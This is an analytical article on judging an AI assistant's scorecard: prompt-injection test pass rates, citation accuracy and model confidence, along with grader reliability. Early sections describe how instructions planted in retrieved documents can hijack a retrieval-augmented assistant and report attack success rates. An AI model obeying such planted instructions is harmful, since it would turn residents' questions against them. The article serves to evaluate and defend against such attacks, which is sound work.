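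Competitions have limits too. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to trick an AI system failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attempts like those 6,000. Willison takes the result as a sign that such attacks have become much harder, but still advises against any system where one could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) similarly writes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that prevention in general remains impossible.

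### The chat box and the documents

A retrieval-augmented system reads both user messages and retrieved documents, and an attacker might control either. The city describes its test as 200 prompts, so it probably covered only the messages, and those results are weak evidence of how the system handles attacks in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material succeeded 3.77% of the time. A scorecard that covered only the direct attacks would show a pass rate of about 99.95%. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio of 75 to 1 doesn't measure how much more dangerous documents are than messages.

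Tests of the second route can produce opposite safety rankings for the same models. When OpenAI tested three GPT-5.6 models against hidden instructions, the attack success rate was highest for Sol, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. When Anthropic tested them against the competition attacks, the success rate within fifteen attempts was lowest for Sol at 20.0%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

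The city's exposure depends on who can add to the documents its assistant searches. If only city staff can edit the guidance, an outsider has to get past them first. If the assistant also searches partner charities' websites or letters that residents upload, many more people could plant a passage. A planted passage gets a new chance to work each time someone's question retrieves it, without the attacker sending anything more. At a 2% chance per reading, 50 readings would again give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and blocking accounts wouldn't help.

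With retrieval, the attack success rate also depends on whether the denominator includes documents the model never read. When Anthropic tested its browser extension, it calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks that the model encountered. Suppose the city planted 200 test documents, its search returned 50 of them, and the model followed the hidden instruction in four. The success rate is 2% of the planted documents and 8% of those the model read. The 2% figure describes the whole assistant at its current search settings, but the 8% figure is the better warning if the city later retrieves more passages per question.

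### Regressions and proof of flaws

Even imperfect prompts can be good enough for comparing versions of one system, and the comparison is easiest when the change is large. When Anthropic ran the same coding scenarios on both models, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5. But in the computer-use test, one configuration's rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched on extra protections, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts.

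The city should keep the result for each prompt as well as the total, because an update can fix four failures and introduce four others, leaving the total at 196 passes. Once systems pass nearly every prompt, a test can still detect a sudden fall in performance but is of little use for measuring progress. Anthropic retired an older benchmark for this reason, after several releases scored at or near the maximum.

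Failures support a stronger conclusion than passes do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much adversarial testing as a kind of existence proof, which produces examples of bad behaviour without estimating how common it is. If the grader was right, each of the city's four failures proves that the assistant can misbehave in a particular way, even if the 200 prompts don't represent any real population of attacks. The 196 passes can't prove that any type of attack always fails. An engineer would therefore learn more from the four failed prompts and their responses than from the 98% pass rate, particularly if all four involved the same document or the same missing filter.

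## What does citation accuracy show?

The city's second score is 95% citation accuracy. The city counts a citation as accurate if a language model judges that the source supports the claim, but another operator could use the same phrase to mean only that its links work. An invented answer shows how much the choice matters. A tenant asks the city's assistant about a rent supplement and gets five claims:

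| Claim | Citations | Content of the cited pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The supplement is for tenants on low incomes | Two | Both pages support the claim |
| B. You must have lived in the city for one year | One | Last year's rule, which did require one year (the current rule requires two) |
| C. You can apply by telephone | One | Instructions for the online form only |
| D. Payments last twelve months | None | |
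| E. Moving in with a partner does not affect them | None | |

All four links open, so the city could report 100%. Three of the four citations support their claims, which is 75%. Two of the five claims have a source that supports them, which is 40%, and only claim A has a supporting source that is current, which is 20%. An operator could call any of these percentages citation accuracy without an arithmetic error. The 20% figure would be the most useful to the tenant, who may apply a year too early because of claim B.

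### Links, sources and support

A citation should at least link to a page that readers can open, but some systems cite dead links. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined the citations of ten language models with web search. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that no longer opened. One model answered a question about climate change by citing the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, but readers couldn't check it because the link went to a government site that had closed months earlier.

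Models may also invent or misname sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) notes that language models without retrieval, such as the early versions of ChatGPT, commonly made up titles and authors. A retrieval-augmented model can cite passages in its prompt instead of inventing a source, but it can still credit one document with a fact from another.

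A real, correctly named source may not support the claim it is cited for. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, the summary linked to three real pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A grader could reasonably mark the Wikipedia citation as either supporting the claim or failing to support it.

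Graders therefore need a standard for support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one, "attributable to identified sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, and had people apply it to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables. A statement meets the standard if it is true based solely on the sources given, so a writer could fairly put "according to this page" in front of it. Claim B passes because the standard doesn't require the page to be current or even right.

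### Precision and recall

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned support into two formulas that researchers now use widely. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits an answer into statements *s*ᵢ, usually sentences, each with a set *C*ᵢ of cited passages. The function φ(*p*, *s*) equals 1 if the text *p* entails the statement *s*, meaning that *s* must be true if *p* is, and 0 otherwise. A language model computes it. The citation recall of a statement is

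recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if *C*ᵢ is not empty and φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise,

where the model reads all the cited passages joined together. The recall of an answer is the average over its statements.

Precision is an average over citations. A citation *c* in *C*ᵢ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0 and φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1.

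Then

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

For the tenant's answer, recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 2/5 and precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4, the same as a simple count. The two methods can differ when a source covers only part of a sentence. Suppose the assistant had written that applicants need two years' residence and a private landlord, and cited a page that covers only residence. The sentence gets a recall of 0, so the citation gets a precision of 0, although the source supports half of the sentence. If the assistant adds a page about landlords, both citations score 1. If it then adds a third page that covers both conditions, the first two count as irrelevant and their scores return to 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

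The choice of scoring formula can change the results a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers with ALCE's formulas and with its own. GPT-3.5's citation precision was 39.5% under ALCE's formula and 72.3% under the paper's. The ranking of the seven models in that comparison also changed. Llama 3 8B went from second-lowest precision under ALCE's formula to highest under the paper's, while Llama 2 7B went from highest to second-lowest.

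The city reports only precision. The 95% Wilson interval for 950 out of 1,000 is about 93.5% to 96.2%, but the real uncertainty is greater because citations in one answer often depend on the same retrieved passages. More seriously, the scorecard omits the number of claims. If the answers contained 2,000 claims and each of the 1,000 citations was attached to a different one, recall would be 47.5%. An operator can also raise precision by citing only its safest claims. Gao and colleagues rightly prioritize recall, because low precision mostly wastes readers' time on useless links, whereas low recall means they can't verify much of the answer.

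Even recall gives every statement equal weight. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer was that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It had two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which was already in the question, but none on the three months. If the sources do mention a novel called *The Choice*, a count by citation gives this answer a high score even though its only useful fact has no citation.

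Good citation scores do not guarantee good answers. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it, even though this left out much of what people had asked about. They also had the 2023 version of ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passages afterwards. Correctness was only slightly lower than with ordinary retrieval (38.3% versus 40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% versus 73.6%). When they generated four responses with retrieval and kept the one with the best citation recall, citation recall rose to 84.8% while correctness stayed at about 40%. This helps readers by letting them check more of what the answers say, but it did not make the answers more complete.

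### Suitable sources

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. Seo and colleagues measured both support and reliability with a dataset called CiteTrace. They had each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answer the same 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They then downloaded the cited pages, which gave them 761,495 usable pairs of a citing sentence and its source.

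A language model graded how faithfully each sentence reflected its source, and classified the sources by type. A table drawn up in advance listed how suitable each type of source is for each subject, so that a personal blog might be acceptable on cooking but not on medicine. Of the citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity and 27.1% were to unsuitable sources. In most of the fidelity failures, the source did not contain the claim at all, although Seo and colleagues describe the fidelity failures as distortions. A further measure was whether the source's purpose fits the question, so a promotional page cited for a factual question would fail. The failure rate on this measure was only 5.1%.

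Models that did better on one of the two main types of failure tended to do worse on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku's rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. A buyer who saw only one of these rates would therefore prefer the model that did worse on the other. The evidence for this trade-off is closer to five cases than ten, because models from the same provider behaved alike, and differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation. The trade-off did not appear in individual citations, where the two failures were statistically independent.

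These differences don't always show in the answers. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's cited the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

The suitability table wouldn't flag claim B in the tenant's answer because it rates the type of source, and last year's city guidance is still an official publication. Checking whether a citation is current requires knowing when each rule took effect, when another replaced it, and which version the assistant cited. The city has this information about its own guidance and could count outdated citations separately. A model that searches the whole web often can't reliably determine whether a source is outdated.

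Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the distinct pages that the models cited. Most of the failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated downloads, so readers may still be able to open pages that are missing from the dataset. They treat their failure rates as lower bounds because the missing pages are of types more likely to be problematic than the rest. This is plausible for suitability but a guess for fidelity, since nobody compared the missing pages with the answers that cited them, and the models may have reported those pages more or less accurately than the others.

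The paper is also inconsistent about how many answers these failures affect. The abstract reports that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, while the introduction puts the figure at 90%. The results section gives a range of 71.3% to 96.1% of responses, not users, depending on the model. The failures still affect many answers, because they accumulate when an answer has many citations. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity, but it averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure.

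The city's 5% failure rate is lower than any of the ten models achieved on fidelity, but its assistant has the easier task of searching a small set of official documents instead of the web. The rate would also be higher if it counted answers with at least one unsupported citation. If the 1,000 citations came from 250 answers with four each, the 50 unsupported ones could affect anywhere from 13 answers (about 5%) to 50 (20%). The city should publish the rate by answer too, because residents read whole answers.

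### Google's AI Overviews

The AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times and found that accuracy rose while support from sources fell. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the summaries, and did so again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions built by OpenAI. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among the accurate answers, the share whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

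Multiplying these figures shows that the share of answers that were both accurate and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's own figure for Gemini 3 is 39%. An operator could have truthfully reported an improvement by publishing only accuracy, or a decline by publishing only full support.

The decline is hard to interpret because the two measures cover different things. Accuracy concerns only the answer to the question, whereas full support requires a source for every claim in the summary, including any extra facts, so longer summaries are less likely to pass. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, 59% of five-claim summaries would have full support, but only 43% of eight-claim summaries would. Gemini 3 may have supported its claims less well, or it may have made more of them. Oumi's account gives only a single per-claim rate,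 67% supported, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google prefers. This answers the objection about errors better than the one about searches, because the smaller version draws on the same questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, since at least one AI model had already answered each one incorrectly, and that OpenAI designed the benchmark for use without internet access. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday searches. The comparison between October and February is more reliable because the questions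 were the same both times.

Oumi also has a commercial interest. It sells tools for building AI models, used its own unreleased model to judge support, and advertises its platform in its account of the test. In the headline of that account, Oumi calls 50% of AI Overviews untrustworthy, but if trustworthy means accurate and fully supported, as Oumi defines it, the untrustworthy share would be 61%. Oumi analysed only summaries whose links pointed to particular fragments of a page and compared the claims with those fragments, so support elsewhere on the page might not have counted.

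*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Oumi's figure is three times as high. Oumi defines the source more narrowly and uses harder questions, and each difference may explain part of the gap.

### Did the model use the source?

A source can support a claim without having contributed to it. A language model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training data, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation of document *a* for statement *s* as faithful if the system retrieved *a*, *a* supports *s*, and *a* causally influenced *s*. They call support "correctness", and the city's 95% figure measures only that.

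A tenant who opens the link and finds the current rule has good evidence for it, wherever the model got its answer. Where the answer came from matters more to the city, which expects answers to change when it edits its guidance. If the assistant learned last year's residence rule in training, replacing the page may not correct the answer. Wallat and colleagues also worry about fields such as law and medicine, where readers may find the documents too complex to check and trust the citation instead.

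Faithfulness is hard to test because a faithful and an unfaithful citation can look identical. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, pasted them into passages that did not otherwise support the claim, and asked the same questions again. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The abstract's "up to 57% of the citations" is therefore a share of the doctored cases, not of the model's ordinary citations.

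Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control in which they pasted nothing. In the control, the model cited every passage that it had already cited for something else, so a high citation rate for such passages doesn't by itself show that the pasted words had an effect. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, pasting in four words attracted the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, but in only 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

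In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but it doesn't prove that the original answer came from memory or that the first citation was unfaithful.

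van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the network's internal values from one run into the other, to see which of them changed its tendency to add a citation. Early parts of the network matched a name in the question, such as Uganda, to the same name in the document, and later parts built on that match. The internal representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

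Van Dort and Heuss also restored over 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant components, with a negligible effect on correctness. This suggests that whether the model cites a source depends partly on a different mechanism from the one that produces the answer. However, they didn't trace that mechanism, so they can't tell how much the two overlap, and larger models may work differently.

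A more direct test is to change the facts in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the answer contained the false value, the model had used the passages, and if it contained the original, the model had relied on memory. Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, a similar rate to claims that came from the passages. A citation therefore didn't indicate that the model had used the source, and automatic support checks did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

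The rate also depends on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Ignoring an obviously wrong date may be sensible. Changes to benefit rules are usually small and plausible, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for the city, although the city's model could behave differently.

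The city could run this test on a private copy of its guidance by changing the residence requirement from two years to three. If the assistant still answered "two years", it would be relying on memory. With the real guidance, the grader would have marked the same answer and link as a supported citation.

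## Can the automatic graders behind the scores be trusted?

The city's 95% citation accuracy is the share of citations that a language model judged to support their claims. The scorecard doesn't report whether anyone checked the 950 citations the model accepted. Every grader makes some mistakes, and a lenient one can raise a score by several points without any change in the answers. If the city measured how often its grader accepts bad citations and rejects good ones, it could estimate the true accuracy from the reported figure.

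### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders count shared words. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the city's page contains the sentence "Applicants must have lived in the city for two years". Compared with that sentence, the false claim "Applicants must have lived in the city for one year" scores 8/12, or 0.67, while the true claim "You need two years' residence to qualify" scores 2/15, or 0.13. Adversarial tests sometimes use a similar rule that passes any response containing a phrase such as "I cannot help with that", even if the response goes on to help.

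Embedding similarity compares the vectors of two texts, as the search step does. It recognises paraphrases but can miss wrong facts. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (2026), Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues audited an assistant for World Bank documents on behalf of the United Nations' computing centre (UNICC) and the Swiss university EPFL. They ran it with the Swiss model Apertus and with OpenAI's GPT-5. On single-fact questions, the two models' answers were almost equally similar to the reference answers (90.6% for Apertus and 92.0% for GPT-5), but two language-model graders judged 69.0% of Apertus's answers correct and 84.7% of GPT-5's. In one answer, Apertus gave Madagascar the grant that belonged to Comoros, and Comoros the grant that belonged to Mozambique. The similarity score stayed high because the answer contained mostly the right names and amounts.

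Entailment models are trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. The function φ in Gao and colleagues' citation formulas is one such model. A prompted language model is more flexible, because the operator can state the standard of support in plain language and change it without retraining the model. Researchers usually test automatic graders against human verdicts, but people are slow and don't always agree. In the UNICC audit, two people who checked the quality of the test questions agreed on every label for three of five criteria, but one had first revised some labels after discussing the rules.

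### Testing graders against people

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human verdicts on whether cited evidence supports a sentence, using 1,610 sentences from four datasets. The scorers give numbers rather than verdicts, so the paper uses AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well those numbers separate supported sentences from unsupported ones. AUROC is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen supported sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen unsupported one, counting ties as half. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

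The table shows four of the eight scorers, plus Claude Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues gave Claude about 100 sentences per dataset and prompted it to rate how well each sentence was supported, from 0 to 1. BERTScore matches the individual words of two texts by their embeddings, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
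| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Of the eight scorers, the entailment model is the best on short claims, but it scores 0.53 on LFQA, close to chance. BERTScore does best there. None of the eight was within the margin of error of the best scorer on all four datasets. Another entailment model scored 0.72 on LFQA, so the low score reflects a fault in this model rather than in entailment models in general. Long evidence may be part of the cause, since evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA. But when Ding and colleagues compared evidence of similar length, the model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA.

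A grader chosen for its average record can still fall well short of the best one on new data. When Ding and colleagues picked the grader with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best grader there. When they used MiniCheck on every dataset, the gap was only 0.04. They recommend testing candidate graders on human-labelled examples from the operator's own data, which for the city means its guidance and its assistant's answers. The study covers only English, and it doesn't show that a poor choice of grader would change which of two complete systems looks better.

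### From the reported score to the true rate

AUROC doesn't determine the score an operator will publish. To turn ratings into verdicts, the operator has to choose a cut-off, and a lower cut-off accepts more citations of both kinds. Let *a* be the share of supported citations that the grader accepts (the true-positive rate, or sensitivity) and *b* the share of unsupported citations that it accepts (the false-positive rate). If θ is the true share of supported citations, the expected score is

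*p* = *a*θ + *b*(1 − θ).

The first term counts correct acceptances and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It applies equally to an imperfect grader.

Suppose the city's grader accepts 99% of supported citations and 60% of unsupported ones. A reported 95% then implies a true rate of (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.99 − 0.60), or about 90%. In whole citations:

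| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 888 | 9 | 897 |
| Unsupported | 62 | 41 | 103 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The assistant has 103 unsupported citations, about twice as many as the scorecard implies. The grader judges 929 of the 1,000 citations correctly, so the city could truthfully call it 93% accurate. That is only 32 more than a grader that accepted every citation would get right, and such a grader would report a perfect score. If the city's grader accepted 80% of unsupported citations instead of 60%, a reported score of 95% would imply that only about 79% of citations were supported.

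Grader errors can also make a score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This grader overstates accuracy when the true rate is below 75% and understates it above that, so a system that is right 95% of the time would score about 87%.

The same formula applies to the 98% adversarial pass rate. If the grader never marks a safe response as a failure but misses half of the successful attacks, the true pass rate is 96%, and attacks succeed twice as often as reported. If it catches every successful attack but wrongly fails 2% of safe responses, the true pass rate could be 100%. When failures are this rare, a few grading mistakes can account for all the reported failures or hide an equal number.

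### The correction has its own uncertainty

The city doesn't know *a* and *b*, so it has to estimate them from citations that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues point out that reports commonly give the raw share of accepted answers with no correction and no interval. They give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

Var(θ) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / (*a* − *b*)²,

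where *n* is the number of automatic verdicts, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported citations that people checked. Grading more citations automatically shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people check 100 supported and 100 unsupported citations, and the grader accepts 99 of the supported ones and 60 of the unsupported ones. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, adjusted for small samples, then runs from about 84% to 99%. The interval for the raw score was 93.5% to 96.2%, which looks far more precise but doesn't account for the grader's mistakes.

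The city could do better without the automatic grader. If people checked 200 citations chosen at random and found 180 supported, the Wilson interval would be about 85% to 93%. This would also be less work than finding 100 unsupported citations, which would mean checking roughly 1,000 if only about a tenth are unsupported. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected automatic grader gives a more precise estimate than people alone, which depends on the grader's error rates and the true score. If the city's grader accepted only 5% of unsupported citations, the same two samples of 100 would give an interval of about 87% to 94%, slightly narrower than the one from 200 random checks.

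The difference *a* − *b*, called Youden's index or *J*, summarises how informative a grader's verdicts are. It is 0.39 in the city's first case and 0.19 in the second. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting *J* with a confidence interval, because the correction divides by *J* and becomes unstable when *J* is small. Switching to another formula often doesn't help much then, and the operator should treat every estimate with more caution.

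### Errors that differ between systems

Two systems with the same true attack success rate can get different scores from the same grader. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses. On the second, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses. Chouldechova and colleagues also report a real case in which graders often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

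Borrowing a grader's error rates from another system is therefore risky. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, provided that *a* and *b* stay the same. Fiedler objects that they often don't. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The city therefore needs to measure the grader on its own assistant's answers, even if a vendor has already measured it on another assistant's.

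A grader may also favour its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this alongside other known biases, such as preferring long answers or whichever of two answers comes first. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrate themselves.

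Detailed grading instructions don't necessarily remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds it even in graders that work through a list of criteria. The bias is stronger when the grader recognises an answer as its own. On a medical and a programming benchmark, it is also stronger when answers are longer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style and data from the later stages of training as possible factors. If shared training data contribute, a grader from a different developer is safer.

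The city's scorecard doesn't name the grading model, so a reader can't tell whether the assistant is in effect grading its own answers. Most of this research is about the quality of whole answers, and the effect could be smaller on a narrower question, such as whether a page supports a claim. Any effect could raise the city's score even though nobody tuned the assistant to score well with its grader.

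Graders can also change over time. In *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether 300 answers were faithful to the retrieved documents. When they repeated the test on the same day, 88% of the verdicts stayed the same. Eleven weeks later, with identical inputs, only 56% did (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement), and the share of answers judged faithful was 15 percentage points higher. GPT-4.1 agreed with its earlier verdicts no more often than chance, and the share it judged faithful rose by 41 points.

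Akarsu and colleagues specify a dated version of each model, so fixing the version may not be enough to keep verdicts stable. They don't identify the cause, and the answers came from a single set of artificial aerospace documents, so the size of the shift may not be typical. Still, a shift of even a few points could be mistaken for an improvement in the city's assistant. The city can rule that out by having the grader re-mark a batch of old answers each time it marks new ones.

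### Two attack success rates for the same responses

One safety test in the UNICC audit shows how much two graders can differ. Dandapani and colleagues sent the Apertus assistant 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and graded the responses twice. HarmBench's own classifier put the attack success rate at 2.19%, while Llama 3.3, a general language model given the same grading instructions, put it at 12.81%. An operator could have reported a pass rate of 97.8% or 87.2%, depending on the grader.

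Most of the difference comes from responses that the classifier never graded. It returned errors on 152 of the 320 responses (47.5%) because they were too long. The 2.19% attack success rate equals 7 of 320, and the published confidence interval also fits a sample of 320, so the errors must have stayed in the denominator and counted as failed attacks. The audit defines the rate as successful attacks divided by responses scored, which would make it 7 of 168, or 4.2%.

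Leaving the errors out would still give too low a rate, because the long responses were more often harmful, at least by Llama 3.3's verdicts. The appendix gives enough detail to separate the two groups:

| HarmBench classifier's result | Responses | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 168 | 7 | 10 |
| Error | 152 | None | 31 |
| Total | 320 | 7 | 41 |

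Llama 3.3 flagged 20% of the responses that the classifier couldn't process and 6% of the rest. Where both gave a verdict, they disagreed on only five responses, but those were nearly half of the 11 that at least one of them flagged.

Neither count is exact. One person checked 46 of Llama 3.3's verdicts and disagreed with four. In all four, Llama had flagged a response that the person considered safe, so the 12.81% is probably somewhat too high. The auditors read the seven responses that the classifier had counted as successes and found two clear ones, both invented claims about American politicians, and five borderline cases. In one borderline case, a request for song lyrics had produced material about the World Bank.

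The auditors disclose the errors and name Llama 3.3 as their main grader for HarmBench. But in the abstract they report the classifier's result, in which Apertus trails GPT-5 by 2.19 percentage points. The gap is 12.50 points when Llama 3.3 does the grading, so someone who reads only the abstract would greatly underestimate it.

GPT-5 raised a different problem by returning empty responses to 11.6% of the prompts in HarmBench, 11.0% in JailbreakBench and 28.8% in StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT grader counted these as refusals, while the auditors put those from the other two benchmarks in a separate "ambiguous" category. Counting the attack as failed is reasonable, because an empty response reveals nothing harmful. Calling it a refusal is harder to justify, because it may come from a technical fault and doesn't show that the model can recognise a harmful request.

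If 58 of the city's 200 responses were empty, roughly the StrongREJECT share, only 142 of the responses behind the 98% pass rate would be actual replies. Once engineers fixed the fault, the assistant might answer some of those 58 prompts in full, and the earlier test would give no indication of what it would say.

### When language-model graders are worth using

Language models can grade thousands of answers after every update, which few operators could afford to have people do. They are also better than many cheaper scorers. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, Opus 4.8 stayed well above chance on all four datasets and did much better than the eight automatic scorers on ExpertQA, the hardest. But it cost about a hundred times as much to run and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 sentences. Counting each of those as a neutral 0.5 lowered its AUROC only to between 0.71 and 0.89.

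How closely language-model graders agree with people depends on the task. In the UNICC audit, graders matched one person's verdicts 91% of the time on whether a response was harmful and 88% on whether it was a refusal. The two graders matched the person's verdicts on whether an answer was correct only 54% and 59% of the time. Dandapani and colleagues attribute this partly to questions with several acceptable answers, on which strict and lenient readers can reasonably differ. These percentages come from samples that deliberately over-represented some kinds of response, so they don't measure how often the graders would be right in ordinary use.

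Adding another language model as a grader is a weak check. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 sentences. The models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). They may share the same mistakes, or they may consistently apply a different standard from the one people used. Either way, such agreement doesn't show that the city's 95% is right by its own benefits officers' standard.

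The city's adversarial test is small enough that a person could read all 200 responses. Officers could also check the 50 citations that the grader rejected and a random 100 of the 950 that it accepted. If the grader accepts 60% of unsupported citations, as in the first worked case, they should find about 7 unsupported citations among the 100. If it accepts 80%, they should find about 18. Finding 7 would put the true rate of supported citations at roughly 83% to 93%, and officers would not need to estimate *a* and *b*.

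## What does average model confidence show?

The city's third score, an average confidence of 0.91 over 5,000 answers, is the only one that involved no grader. Most of the quantities that operators call confidence are probabilities of something other than the answer being right. Unless the averaged numbers are probabilities of being right, the score does not mean that the system was right 91% of the time, though a resident could easily read it that way.

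### Five numbers called confidence

The scorecard doesn't identify which of these the city averaged:

| Number | What it describes | What it is a probability of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | How likely the model was to produce this text | The wording |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | Getting the same answer again |
| Stated confidence | A figure the model writes when asked | Nothing, until someone checks it against outcomes |
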